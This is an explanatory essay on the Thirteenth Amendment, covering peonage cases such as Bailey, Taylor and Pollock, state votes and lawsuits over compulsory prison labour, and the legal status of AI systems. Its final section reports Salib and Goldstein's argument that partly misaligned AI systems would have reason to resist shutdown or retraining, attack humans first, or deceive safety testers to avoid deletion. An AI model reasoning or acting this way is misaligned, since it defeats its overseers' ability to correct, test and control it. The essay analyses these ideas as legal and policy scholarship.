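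This answer creates a difficulty for Hughes too, because if lawsuits were useless and prosecution was forbidden, planters might stop making the advances that some families needed to get through the winter. Hughes did not discuss this risk. But employers had other ways to limit their losses, such as lending less or offering terms that made people want to stay. Riverside could also have collected its $15 in three months by deducting $5 a month. Spreading the deductions over a year left Bailey with more to live on each month, but it also kept him open to prosecution until the contract had almost ended.

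Holmes's second argument is weaker. His example was a worker who moved to a neighbouring plantation for better pay at the busiest time of year, which is what free workers do when employers compete for them. If a jury could treat this as a sign of fraud, accepting a better offer would count as evidence against the worker. Holmes also relied on fair juries while reviewing a verdict that rested on no direct evidence of what Bailey had intended in December. Hughes's argument does not depend on the jury's character, because even conscientious jurors may convict when a judge tells them that the evidence is legally sufficient.

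### What the ruling left in place

Hughes struck down the Alabama law only "in so far as" it made quitting without repaying prima facie evidence of the crime. Alabama could still punish workers if it proved fraud by other evidence, and employers could still sue. The ruling did not address the forfeiture of wages, so an employer might still keep a year's pay from someone who left early. It also did not restrict vagrancy laws, enticement laws or convict leasing.

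Hughes also dismissed "at once" from consideration the fact that Bailey was Black, and proposed to treat the law as if New York or Idaho had passed it. The law's wording did not mention race, and he found no proof of discrimination in the record. The federal government, which supported Bailey, had argued that the legislature was aiming at Black farm labourers, and pointed out that every reported case under the law involved a farm labourer. Hughes did not have to decide whether the law denied Bailey equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment, because the Thirteenth was enough to reverse the conviction.

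Bernstein and Somin (2004), in *Judicial Power and Civil Rights Reconsidered*, quote a history of the Court that calls *Bailey* its first decision since 1880 to side with Black people on an important question of race relations. Oddly, the Court refused to discuss race in the decision, but this had practical advantages. Workers could rely on *Bailey* without proving how officials treated white people. The need for such proof was a serious obstacle to challenging neutrally worded vagrancy laws. White and immigrant workers could also rely on *Bailey*. The disadvantage was that the Court did not address the local officials who chose whom to arrest or the jurors who convicted those arrested.

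### How the states responded

The ruling bound every state, but each legislature had to change its own statute or wait for someone to challenge it. A federal court had already held a similar South Carolina law unconstitutional. Bernstein and Somin's account and later Supreme Court opinions show that other states responded unevenly.

| State | What happened to the presumption of fraud after *Bailey* |
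|---|---|
| Alabama | The legislature passed a new law without it. |
| North Carolina | The state supreme court struck it down soon afterwards, but the legislature did not delete it until 1943. |
| Arkansas | The legislature removed its law in 1921. |
| Mississippi | It appeared in the state code of 1917 but not in the code of 1930. |
| Georgia | The state supreme court upheld it in 1912, and it survived until 1942. |
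| Florida | The legislature dropped it in 1913 and restored it in 1919, and it survived until 1944. |

Georgia's supreme court upheld the state's law despite *Bailey* by relying on a difference in the rules about testimony. Alabama had prevented the accused from explaining his motives, while Georgia let him make an unsworn statement to the jury. Hughes had mentioned Alabama's rule several times, which gave the Georgia court some basis for the distinction. But his main argument did not depend on that rule, since a state that cannot punish quitting does not gain the power to do so by letting the accused speak.

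### Did *Bailey* reduce peonage?

The legal historian Michael Klarman argues that *Bailey* and *Reynolds* had little effect on peonage. His evidence includes letters to the NAACP about forced labour in several Southern states and a 1921 federal report on peonage in Georgia. Bernstein and Somin dispute his conclusion, citing the historian Pete Daniel, who found that complaints of peonage in Alabama "fell off abruptly" after the ruling.

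These findings are easier to reconcile than has been argued. Georgia kept its law for another thirty-one years, so peonage there in 1921 is poor evidence of what happened when a state lost such a law. Alabama lost its law and complaints there fell, as would be expected if the law had helped planters hold workers, although a single state is limited evidence for this.

Complaints are also an unreliable measure of how many people employers were holding. Bernstein and Somin note that even preliminary investigations frightened some planters into murdering witnesses, and they cite a book on the killing of eleven plantation workers in 1921. They take this as a sign that planters feared federal prosecution, but the murders also gave workers a strong reason not to complain. Daniel himself found that people who investigated rural areas in the 1920s considered peonage widespread, although there were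 fewer complaints than twenty years earlier.

Bernstein and Somin's better evidence is how legislators behaved. Alabama's legislature kept amending its law to get around the courts, and Florida's restored the presumption six years after dropping it. They would have had little reason to do this if planters could hold workers just as well by private violence. Violence was risky, and a planter had to pay the men who carried it out, whereas taxpayers paid for a sheriff's arrest. Some planters who were willing to have a worker prosecuted would also have hesitated to chain him up. Bernstein and Somin concede that legislators may only have wanted to show planters that they cared, but think it more likely that the laws were useful.

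Migration is less helpful as evidence of *Bailey*'s effect. The historian William Cohen believed that involuntary servitude was in decline by 1911 or earlier. He pointed out that Mississippi lost more than 15% of its Black population in the 1910s and South Carolina almost 30% in the 1920s, which would have been impossible if the South had been "a vast jail". These figures show that very large numbers of people could leave, but not that *Bailey* made it possible, since Northern jobs were also attracting them and South Carolina's law had run into trouble in the courts before the ruling.

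*Bailey* probably made it harder to use the courts against workers who quit, at least in states that obeyed it. It did much less for workers whom employers held by force or by threats of arrest on other charges. These workers depended on federal prosecutors, who often declined to act.

### Circular 3591

On 12 December 1941, Attorney General Francis Biddle sent every federal prosecutor new instructions in *Circular No. 3591* (1941). The circular begins with a review of the department's files on peonage. Prosecutors had turned down many complaints, mainly because they found no debt.

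*Clyatt* had made debt an essential part of peonage. As an unintended result, an employer who held someone at gunpoint but never claimed that the person owed him money was not guilty of peonage.

The circular cites a section of the criminal code that punished holding anyone in involuntary servitude, whether or not there was a debt, contrary to Klarman's belief that no federal law banned involuntary servitude as such. Prosecutors had considered that section in only a "negligible number" of the complaints, so the main obstacle by then was their choice of charges rather than a lack of laws.

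Biddle told prosecutors to build cases on involuntary servitude and slavery, and to treat any debt as additional evidence of intimidation. His instructions covered several methods that employers had used since the 1860s. Threatening workers with arrest could be a crime even if the law used to arrest them was valid. Falsely accusing a man of an offence in order to hire him after his conviction could also be a crime. Neither kind treatment nor the worker's consent was a defence, because nobody in the United States could sell himself "as a peon or slave".

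The circular also told federal prosecutors to warn magistrates and sheriffs that state laws enforcing labour contracts with criminal penalties violated the Thirteenth Amendment, and that officials who applied them might themselves be prosecuted. New complaints would go to the Civil Rights Section in Washington, and no prosecutor could start a case without the department's approval. The first decision on a complaint would therefore no longer be made by prosecutors' offices that had often declined to act.

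The circular is good evidence that complaints were still arriving thirty years after *Bailey* and that the government had neglected many of them. It does not show how many people employers were holding or how many prosecutions followed. It also did not immediately stop local officials from enforcing the old laws. In January 1943, more than a year after Biddle's warning, Florida officials arrested a labourer named Pollock over a $5 advance.

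### Taylor v. Georgia

A month after the circular, the Supreme Court struck down the Georgia law that had survived since 1903. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Georgia* (1942) concerned a Black labourer who, according to his employer, R. L. Hardie, had taken an advance of $19.50 and agreed to work it off at $1.25 a day:

$19.50 ÷ $1.25 a day = 15.6 days

Hardie testified that Taylor had neither done the work nor returned the money. Taylor had mentioned being sick, but Hardie had seen no sign of it. Taylor could not testify under oath, but in an unsworn statement he generally denied making the agreement or receiving the money. The jury convicted him of an offence punishable by up to twelve months on a chain gang.

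These facts favored the state more than those in *Bailey* did. Bailey had worked for more than a month, while Taylor, on Hardie's account, had done none of the work, which made his case closer to Holmes's example of a man who takes the money and leaves in the morning. The Court reversed the conviction anyway. Justice James Byrnes found no material difference between the two states' laws. Under both, anyone who took an advance and could not repay it had to stay at work or risk punishment, and Byrnes held that "such coerced labor is peonage". He also corrected the Georgia court's reading of *Bailey*, explaining that Alabama's restriction on testimony had made a bad law harsher, but that the law would have been invalid without it.

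### Pollock v. Williams

Florida's legislature re-enacted its own version in 1943, the year after *Taylor*. By then the state had convicted Pollock, an illiterate Black labourer who had taken a $5 advance from a company in October 1942 and had not worked it off. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), he pleaded guilty without a lawyer on the day of his arrest, and a county judge sentenced him to a $100 fine or sixty days in jail. Pollock later said he had thought that quitting while he owed his employer money made him guilty.

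A Florida judge released him, but the state supreme court sent him back to jail. It reasoned that the presumption had played no part in the case, because he had pleaded guilty and there was no trial at which anyone could use it. Without the presumption, in the court's view, the statute was an ordinary law against fraud.

Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the majority, rejected this argument. Florida's legislature had repeatedly enacted the presumption even though the courts had made it useless in a contested case. Jackson could find no purpose for it except to frighten people out of contesting the charge. Pollock's misunderstanding supports Jackson, since his belief about his guilt matched the presumption almost exactly. Fighting the case was also expensive, as Pollock had to post a $500 bond to appeal, a hundred times what he owed. Florida already had general laws against fraud, but only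 courts whose judges had to be lawyers could try charges under them.

Justice Stanley Reed dissented, joined by Chief Justice Harlan Stone. Reed accepted that the presumption was invalid but saw no proof that it had caused Pollock's guilty plea. Pollock had not claimed that anyone coerced him, and nothing in the record ruled out that he had committed fraud. Reed thought that a state should be able to punish a labourer who takes money he never intends to earn, just as it punishes someone who writes a bad cheque. The record was thin, as Reed said, because the charge merely repeated the words of the statute and gave no facts that would amount to fraud, so Pollock's plea admitted nothing more specific.

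Jackson agreed that states could punish real fraud by workers, but he doubted that removing the presumption would be enough to make a law like Florida's safe. He cited Maine, where the legislature had passed a similar law for the lumber industry in 1907, without a presumption. Recruiters in Boston misled workers about the camps, some of which were a walk of sixty or seventy miles into the forest. Many left before they had worked off their fares and supplies. One local justice made defendants prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they had not intended fraud, and another ignored intent altogether. If a convicted man agreed to go back, the employer paid his fine and costs and added them to his debt. A federal commission concluded that Maine had probably had "the most complete system of peonage in the entire country".

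Maine's experience also makes *Bailey* look like a less secure victory. Alabama's later law, like Maine's, left out the presumption, so local judges could have kept convicting people on the same evidence. Jackson left open whether a law of this kind could ever be valid, but he stated the rule more broadly than Hughes had, saying that no state could make quitting work "any component of a crime".

He based this rule on the protection that the right to quit gives workers who stay. Their main defence against low pay, long hours or bad treatment is that they can go to another employer. If they cannot leave, Jackson wrote, there is "no power below to redress and no incentive above to relieve" harsh conditions. General Swayne had made much the same argument in Alabama almost eighty years earlier. Jackson added that forced labour also harms free workers, who must compete with it. He still accepted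 forced labour as a punishment for crime, although competition from leased convicts had cut the pay of Tennessee's free miners.

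## Removing the exception: state amendments and prison labour today

The federal Constitution still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, but states may give prisoners more protection. Since 2018, eight states have removed the punishment exception from their own constitutions. Prisons in two of them, Colorado and Alabama, kept punishing prisoners who refused to work, and prisoners in both states sued. The courts applied the same legal test but reached opposite results.

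### How the states voted

According to Michigan Public (2023), Colorado was the first state in modern times to remove the exception, although Rhode Island has banned slavery without exception since 1842. Colorado voters had rejected a similar measure in 2016 (Clarke, *Colorado Voters Approve Constitutional Amendment Abolishing Prison Slavery*).

| State | Year | Voted yes (rounded) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
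| Colorado | 2016 | Just under 50% | Rejected |
| Colorado | 2018 | 66% | Approved |
| Nebraska | 2020 | 68% | Approved |
| Utah | 2020 | 80% | Approved |
| Alabama | 2022 | 76% | Approved, as part of a revised constitution |
| Oregon | 2022 | 56% | Approved |
| Tennessee | 2022 | 80% | Approved |
| Vermont | 2022 | 89% | Approved |
| Louisiana | 2022 | 39% | Rejected |
| Nevada | 2024 | 61% | Approved |
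| California | 2024 | 47% | Rejected |

Georgia, Indiana, Kansas, Michigan and Mississippi are among the states that keep an exception, The Fulcrum reports.

The new texts differ in strength. Utah's ban does not apply to "the otherwise lawful administration of the criminal justice system", which could cover most of what a prison does. Louisiana's proposal had similar wording, and its sponsor eventually urged people to vote no. Vermont's old constitution let the law bind people to work off debts, fines and costs, the same kinds of debts that Alabama planters once took over from convicted defendants.

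Colorado and Alabama are a better test of whether deleting the exception changes practice, because neither state replaced it with a new qualification. Colorado's constitution now reads, "There shall never be in this state either slavery or involuntary servitude."

### Colorado's prisons after the vote

According to its text, Colorado's Amendment A was meant to prohibit compulsory prison labour while leaving prisoners the opportunity to work. State statutes still required every prisoner to take part in work. The Department of Corrections neither reviewed nor changed its policies, according to the Denver District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026), which Judge Sarah Wallace issued on 13 February 2026 after a six-day trial.

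The department said it had never imposed work as a punishment for crime. It argued that the sentence was imprisonment, that work was part of rehabilitation, and that any penalty for refusing to work was a penalty for the refusal. Wallace answered that this reasoning would put no limit on what a prison could do to someone who refused. The department's argument resembles Alabama's defence of its labour law in *Bailey*, in which the state said it was punishing fraud, not quitting.

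Between December 2018 and May 2023 the department held 1,072 disciplinary hearings for failure to work, about twenty a month in a system of some 18,000 prisoners. It handled more than 10,000 other incidents through a separate disciplinary procedure. A prisoner who refused to work could lose television, phone calls, visits and up to thirty days of "good time", which is credit towards earlier parole eligibility. Refusing also raised the prisoner's security score, which could lead to a transfer to a more violent prison.

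The department's written rules did not allow "restrictive housing", its term for short-term solitary confinement, as a penalty for failure to work. Nadia Reed's case shows how staff could impose it anyway. In June 2020 Reed finished a kitchen shift and refused an order to stay for more work. Two other prisoners refused at the same time, so staff charged Reed with creating a disruption as well as failing to work. Officers shackled and strip-searched her, and she spent fourteen days in a cell for at least twenty-three hours a day. The ten points added to her security score moved her to a stricter unit, where, she testified, she was sexually assaulted. The department produced no evidence that she had done anything except refuse the order.

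Timothy West spent eight days in restrictive housing after arriving late for a shift. Nobody had told him that the schedule had changed.

Wallace accepted that such isolation was the exception. Harold Mortis, the prisoner the case is named after, had missed shifts and lost his kitchen job, but the department never isolated him or took away his privileges. Wallace still ruled for all Colorado prisoners, because the policies exposed them all to the threat. Her reasoning is sound because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. Isolation would be rare whether prisoners felt free to refuse work or were too frightened to try.

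Her order prohibited the department from isolating people for refusing to work if the isolation exceeded twenty-two hours a day and lasted more than two days, or three if a weekend intervened. It also banned the double charging that Reed had suffered. In April 2026, *Order Re* (Wallace, 2026) narrowed that second ban so that staff could bring an additional charge if a prisoner had done something besides refusing to work, and left the rest of the order unchanged.

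The state maintained that its prisons did not use forced labour. Covert (2026) notes in *Judge Orders Colorado to Stop Throwing Prisoners in Solitary for Refusing to Work* that officials can still withhold good time and visits under the order. The ruling came more than seven years after the vote and four years after prisoners filed the suit. It fits Davidson's prediction that new wording would achieve little without litigation.

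### Alabama's prisons after the vote

Alabama's voters approved a revised constitution in November 2022. The old section 32 had banned involuntary servitude "otherwise than for the punishment of crime", and the revision dropped those words.

Governor Kay Ivey then issued Executive Order 725, which, according to the prisoners who later sued, required prisons to take good time from people who refused to work. The prison system's revised disciplinary rules, Regulation 403, also permitted solitary confinement. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Stanley v. Ivey*, written by the prisoners' lawyers, presents these measures as the state's response to the amendment and to a prison strike shortly before it. The timing is consistent with that account but does not prove the motive, because the order set standards for good time generally.

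The prisoners in *Stanley* cleaned, cooked and did laundry inside the prisons without pay, and held paid jobs outside through a work-release programme they had chosen to join. Each wanted an outside job but objected to being punished for missing work because of illness or unsafe conditions. They said prison officials had punished these absences with extra unpaid duties, loss of visits, phone calls and good time, and disciplinary reports that could count against them at a parole hearing.

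A trial judge dismissed the suit in August 2024, ruling that the state was immune and the prisoners lacked standing. On 19 December 2025 the Court of Civil Appeals upheld the dismissal on broader grounds. Writing for all five judges in *Stanley v. Ivey*, Fridy (2025) held that none of the prisoners' allegations, even if true, amounted to involuntary servitude.

A separate federal suit from 2023 concerns private employers more directly. The plaintiffs allege that, to keep businesses supplied with workers, Alabama refused parole to people who should have received it (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). One plaintiff, Lakiera Walker, says she worked at a Burger King for $2 a day, according to The Seattle Medium. The plaintiffs ask how someone can be too dangerous to release but safe enough to work unsupervised in a local business. If they are right about parole, the state has a financial interest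 in keeping particular workers in custody, just as Alabama's coal companies had when they faked misconduct reports against skilled miners.

### What counts as compulsion?

Both courts relied on *United States v. Kozminski*, a 1988 U.S. Supreme Court case about two men with intellectual disabilities who worked without pay on a Michigan dairy farm. The Court defined involuntary servitude as work compelled by the use or threat of physical restraint, physical injury or "coercion through law or the legal process". Psychological pressure alone is not enough, but a victim's vulnerability can help show that a physical or legal threat compelled the work.

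The test is difficult to apply in a prison because the state already restrains everyone there. Locking a farm worker in a room obviously changes his situation, but a prisoner is locked up whether or not he works. A court therefore has to decide how much worse the state may make a prisoner's confinement if he refuses to work before the difference amounts to force.

Fridy set a very high standard. He reasoned that losing good time or being placed in solitary confinement changes how a prisoner serves an existing sentence, but does not amount to a new conviction and an additional sentence. He also found that none of the alleged punishments involved physical acts or the threat of them.

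That last step is the weakest in the opinion. Guards put a person in solitary confinement by moving him to a cell and locking him in, which is physical restraint in the ordinary sense. Fridy asked whether solitary confinement was a new criminal sentence, but under *Kozminski* physical restraint and legal coercion are alternatives, so physical restraint should be enough.

Wallace found that isolation for twenty-three hours a day met the test. She drew on Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's distinction, from another prison case, between minor changes in living conditions and penalties severe enough to compel. The psychiatrist Terry Kupers had testified that prisoners fear isolation because they know what it does to people. Wallace also treated the department's rule against isolating people for failure to work as a tacit admission that doing so was unconstitutional. That inference goes too far, because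 the department said it needed those cells for violent prisoners, which would be a reason for the rule whatever the constitution required.

The two rulings differ partly because of procedure. Wallace heard witnesses, while the Alabama court had only a complaint, and its plaintiffs did not say they had personally been punished with solitary confinement. The measures also had different origins. Colorado's voters answered a single question about servitude as a punishment, and the accompanying text rejected the state's power to "compel individuals to labor against their will". Alabama's voters approved a whole constitution, revised partly to remove racist language. The State of Alabama's *State's Response Brief* (2024) argued that voters had not intended to abolish work programmes and that "involuntary servitude" had never covered mandatory housekeeping. However, Fridy did not rely on what voters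 intended, and his statement about solitary confinement makes it unlikely that better evidence would change the result.

The two courts reached different results, but both treated the loss of privileges and good time as insufficient in itself to establish involuntary servitude. Wallace found that the fear of a higher security classification, "while not constituting involuntary servitude compels inmates to work". This distinction follows from *Kozminski*, under which involuntary servitude depends on the means of compulsion as well as its effect.

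David Turner missed work after an injury and was confined to his cell for about twenty hours a day for forty-three days. He could leave for meals, recreation, showers and the toilet, and Wallace considered this very different from isolation. Oddly, her order still allows a prison to do this to someone who refuses to work, but not to isolate him for twenty-three hours a day for a week.

Good time is harder to dismiss as a privilege. Refusing to work can delay a Colorado prisoner's parole eligibility by thirty days. In *Bailey*, the Supreme Court looked past the form of the law to the pressure it put on a worker to stay. A prisoner who expects parole at the first opportunity will feel much the same pressure. The legal difference is that he has no right to parole on that date, and the state describes the thirty days as a benefit he failed to keep.

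Immigration detainees have raised the same issue, but the punishment exception does not apply to them because they are in civil custody. Detainees in Colorado sued the private prison company GEO Group in 2014, alleging that it made them cook and clean under threat of solitary confinement. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let GEO appeal its claim of immunity before trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026) reports. GEO later settled, according to Law360's *GEO Strikes Settlement Before Trial In Colo. Forced Labor Suit*, so no jury decided whether the threat amounted to force.

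### Who works in prison, and for what pay

*On the Fifth Anniversary of Juneteenth as a National Holiday* (Pareene, 2026) cites a 2022 estimate that nearly 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in state and federal prisons work. Law360's *Working While Caged* notes that more than 76% of incarcerated workers told the American Civil Liberties Union that they had been forced to work. They may have counted lost privileges as force, although the courts do not.

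Prisoners produce about $2 billion of goods and services a year. A 2004 estimate put the value of their work maintaining prisons at $9 billion. The second figure is old, but the comparison suggests that the government benefits most from prison labour today. A typical prison worker is more likely to do maintenance work, such as mopping corridors, than to make goods for a company to sell.

Seven states pay nothing for most prison jobs, and Colorado typically pays cents an hour, according to Covert. Campaigners estimate the wages that prisoners lose at $18 billion a year. Spread over 800,000 people, this comes to:

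$18 billion ÷ 800,000 = $22,500 each

Over a 2,000-hour full-time year, that is $11.25 an hour, well above the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The estimate therefore depends on valuing the work above the legal minimum in many states, and it would be lower if many prisoners worked part-time.

California's experience suggests that prisoners' pay can improve without a constitutional amendment. Its voters kept the exception in 2024, but the state has since agreed to pay the minimum wage to prisoners who fight fires. In a law review note, Bamieh (2024) argues that the state amendments will let prisoners choose whether to work and entitle them to the minimum wage. Neither the Colorado nor the Alabama ruling supports the claim about wages.

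### For and against compulsory prison work

Prisons depend on prisoners' labour to run. At Fremont, a prison in Colorado, forty to fifty prisoners work each kitchen shift under five to seven staff. If a whole shift refused to work, the staff could not feed everyone, and hungry prisoners are a danger to one another and to guards. Hiring cooks to replace the prisoners would cost taxpayers money. When Denver7 asked about the effects of the ruling, the department declined to discuss future staffing.

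Supporters of compulsory work also argue that it gives people a routine and skills they can use after release. Colorado's amendment cited these benefits as a reason to offer work, but they do not show that prisons need to punish people who decline it. Brian Fischer, a former head of New York's state prisons, testified that relying on discipline alone was counterproductive for teaching good work habits.

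Prisoners sometimes have good reasons to refuse to work. Mortis has asthma and was washing dishes in a crowded kitchen during the COVID-19 pandemic. Outside prison, he could have looked for a safer job. Prisoners need the protection that Jackson described in *Pollock* more than most people do, because they have only one possible employer.

Colorado already runs housing units that reward good conduct with laptops, thicker mattresses and more time out of the cell, so it has other ways to attract workers. Such rewards can become threats, since a prisoner who stops working may lose his place in the unit, but he would return to ordinary prison life rather than solitary confinement.

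The case for requiring prisoners to work is strongest for the chores that any shared household needs, particularly cleaning up after oneself. It is much weaker for long shifts in a prison kitchen, which the state could staff by paying more, and weakest for jobs with private companies such as Burger King, because prisons don't depend on that work to feed the people in them.

### The proposed federal amendment

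Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative William Lacy Clay introduced the Abolition Amendment in Congress in December 2020. It would forbid slavery and involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses and ratification by thirty-eight states. By Pareene's count, which includes Utah, only nine states had an unqualified ban in their own constitutions by June 2026. Bamieh saw little hope of changing the federal text, and Pareene called it a long-term project.

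If the amendment passed, it would override the exceptions that Georgia, Mississippi and other states have kept, and it would bind federal prisons, which no state constitution can do. But it would leave the meaning of "involuntary servitude" to the courts. Under Fridy's reading of *Kozminski*, a prison could still put people in solitary confinement for refusing to work.

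## The legal position of AI systems and proposals to replace ownership

The Thirteenth Amendment has so far protected only human beings. Companies own AI systems as they own other software and machines, and *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) describes these systems as "tools and property". Some lawyers and philosophers expect later systems to have their own goals, and perhaps feelings, and ask whether anyone should own them. Such a system would be an AI person if the law recognised it as a person with claims of its own, or if morality required people to treat it as one.

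### What the owner of an AI system can do

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer calculates by training the model on data. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run as many copies as they like. The podcast host Daniel Filan explains in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* that developers of the most advanced models usually keep the weights secret and charge customers for access. His guest, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to end this arrangement for highly capable systems.

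A developer may copy, alter, restrict or delete its model, and these rights closely match the seven powers of a slave owner. The developer keeps the model running for as long as it likes, chooses its work and takes the revenue (powers 1 to 3). It can license or sell the weights (power 6), and it owns every copy, the nearest equivalent to a claim on children (power 7). If a model copied itself to an outside server, Salib expects that the whole legal system would help the developer shut it down (power 5).

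The power to punish (power 4) has changed the most. A slaveholder could whip a man for refusing to work but could not make him stop wanting to refuse. A developer can try to do this to an AI model by retraining it.

Salib gives an example of what it means to have no property. If a future OpenAI model saved cryptocurrency and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, took it, the model would have no legal complaint, because the law would already treat the coins as Altman's.

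The comparison with slavery covers only legal powers. Enslaved people suffered under those powers, but Chesterman sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious.

### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho has barred granting AI personhood since July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Utah and North Dakota have passed similar measures.

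| State | What the measure does | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars the granting of personhood to AI | In force since 1 July 2022 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Passed |
| North Dakota | Does the same | Passed |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in state law | Became law in April |
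| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House, with no recorded action after 21 April |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood and legal rights as a spouse, manager or property owner | Under consideration |

Tennessee's law passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy. FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted law mentions only the word "person". Orrick describes a wider exclusion that also covers "human being", "life" and "natural person", which is closer to the bill the sponsors first announced.

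Those sponsors gave their reasons in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Companies had appointed robots as chief executives, and candidates in Wyoming and abroad had tried to run AI systems for public office. The definition could help keep software off a ballot or out of a boardroom wherever the law requires a "person". It does much less about the sponsors' other concern, deaths linked to AI companions, beyond confirming that families must sue a company rather than a chatbot.

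In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard argued that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights "than a hammer would". He also worried about reports of people trying to marry AI companions. The House passed his bill 94 to 2, according to LexBlog, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no later progress. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) connects the state's general caution with President Trump's instruction that states not stifle the technology. Ohio's bill, described in *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition*, goes furthest in listing the roles an AI system could not hold.

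Maynard's comparison holds only for a system that, like a hammer, has no interests and so can't be wronged. The statutes make no exception for a system that has interests. Legislatures can repeal these laws, and Congress could override them, but until then they matter because most American law on contracts, property and injuries is state law. Anyone who wanted to give AI systems rights in those fields would have to change state law.

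### Tilikum and the Thirteenth Amendment

The closest precedent on whether the Thirteenth Amendment protects non-human beings is *Tilikum v. Sea World*. In 2011 the animal rights group PETA sued SeaWorld in the name of Tilikum and four other orcas, arguing that the company held them in slavery. A federal judge in California dismissed the case the next year, ruling that the amendment "only applies to 'humans'".

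The judge reasoned that "slavery" and "involuntary servitude" had always referred to persons, and relied on a remark in the *Slaughter-House Cases* that the word "involuntary" can apply only to human beings. The judge also saw support for this reading in the punishment exception, because only persons can commit crimes and be convicted of them.

A court that followed *Tilikum* would quickly dismiss a claim on behalf of an AI system. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one treated "humans" and "persons" as the same thing, though they differ in law. Courts convict corporations, which are legal persons but not human, so the argument from criminal punishment does not show that the amendment covers only humans.

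A lawyer for an AI system could also argue that the judges of 1873 were not thinking about artificial minds. They were distinguishing forced service by people from legal burdens on land, which lawyers also call servitudes. On this argument, work is involuntary when the worker understands what it means to give up its labour, can agree or refuse, and has to work anyway. An AI system might have this understanding, which an orca probably lacks.

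The argument takes two further conditions from the punishment exception, so an AI system would qualify for protection against forced labour only if courts could also impose such labour on it as a punishment. The system would have to understand that a court could do this, and courts would need a practical way to make it obey.

Understanding and refusal might be enough to qualify someone for protection, but they cannot be necessary for it. A newborn baby understands neither wages nor criminal sentences, yet the amendment freed enslaved infants along with everyone else. Chesterman records the same objection to a New York ruling that refused to treat captive chimpanzees as persons because they could not bear legal duties. Critics replied that infants and people in comas cannot bear them either.

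Refusal would also be hard to prove. Developers already train models to turn down certain requests, so a model that declines a task may be doing what its owner wanted. A court would need evidence that the objection came from the system's own goals.

Making AI systems legal persons would not settle whether the Thirteenth Amendment protects them. A corporation is a legal person, and its shareholders can sell or dissolve it without enslaving anyone. A threat to delete a program also does not fit easily into the kinds of compulsion that *Kozminski* recognised. For now, the amendment would probably not protect an AI system, and a legislature is more likely than a court to change the system's legal position.

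### Rights to contract, own property and sue

The most detailed proposal for new legislation is based on human safety and does not assume that AI systems are conscious. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving certain AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. It assumes that these systems will be partly misaligned, so that some of their goals conflict with what people want.

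Salib and Goldstein argue that ownership makes such systems dangerous. A company has a strong reason to shut down or retrain a model that shares only some of the company's goals, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The model can expect this and has reason to resist, since either outcome would prevent it from achieving its own goals. People who expect resistance then have reason to act first.

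This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3 for each side | Humans 0, AI 4 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 4, AI 0 | 1 for each side |

Attacking scores 4 instead of 3 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying peaceful.

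Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary commercial contracts between humans and AI systems. For example, people might sell a system computing time for its own projects in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. A court could enforce that contract because the court would still exist after a breach. A treaty between humans and AI systems would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

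Enforcement makes dishonesty less rewarding. In an example Salib gives Filan, a buyer who takes goods without paying gains 5. If the seller sues and wins, the buyer is left with 2, which is less than the honest deal was worth. Both sides can foresee this, so they usually keep their promises and never go to court.

Each completed trade leaves both sides better off and gives them a reason to preserve the other as a trading partner. In the table, suppose that each year of peaceful trade adds 0.5 to both scores. After three years, peace is worth:

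3 + (3 × 0.5) = 4.5

That is more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But if one side attacks, the other still does better by fighting back. Trade therefore makes peace the best choice for a side only if it trusts the other to choose peace too.

Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler reforms. Punishing AI systems for bad behaviour would do little to deter them while they already expect their owners to shut them down. A right not to be shut down would, on its own, lack credibility, since people could withdraw it as the systems grew more powerful. It would also benefit AI systems only at human expense, whereas trade can benefit both.

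The argument applies only to AI systems powerful enough to threaten humans but still vulnerable to them. An overwhelmingly powerful system may have little reason to trade. Salib also concedes that the model is very simple, with only two players and no preference for earlier gains over later ones. Real companies compete, and one might seize a valuable system even if humanity as a whole would lose by it.

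### How much control a developer would lose

The three rights would be of little use if a company could still direct all of a system's time or switch it off for accepting outside work. Salib therefore adds a right not to be simply turned off, and accepts that under his scheme a developer could not keep systems on its own computers and run them only when it chose. People who wanted a system's help would need its agreement. He compares this freedom with a corporation's, although shareholders own corporations and nobody would own the AI system.

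Salib would still let a developer shape a system during its initial training. After that, he would allow monitoring to detect crimes, and the law could impose reporting duties or take money from a system that broke the rules. A system could still be shut down as an extreme punishment. He objects to using constant surveillance to make a system do whatever its owner wants, because that would bring back the conflict the rights were meant to prevent.

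Safety tests before release raise a difficulty for this position. Filan and Salib discuss a fully trained system that turns out to enjoy human suffering, and Salib wasn't sure what should happen to it. Releasing it could be disastrous, but if systems are deleted for failing a test, they have a reason to deceive the testers.

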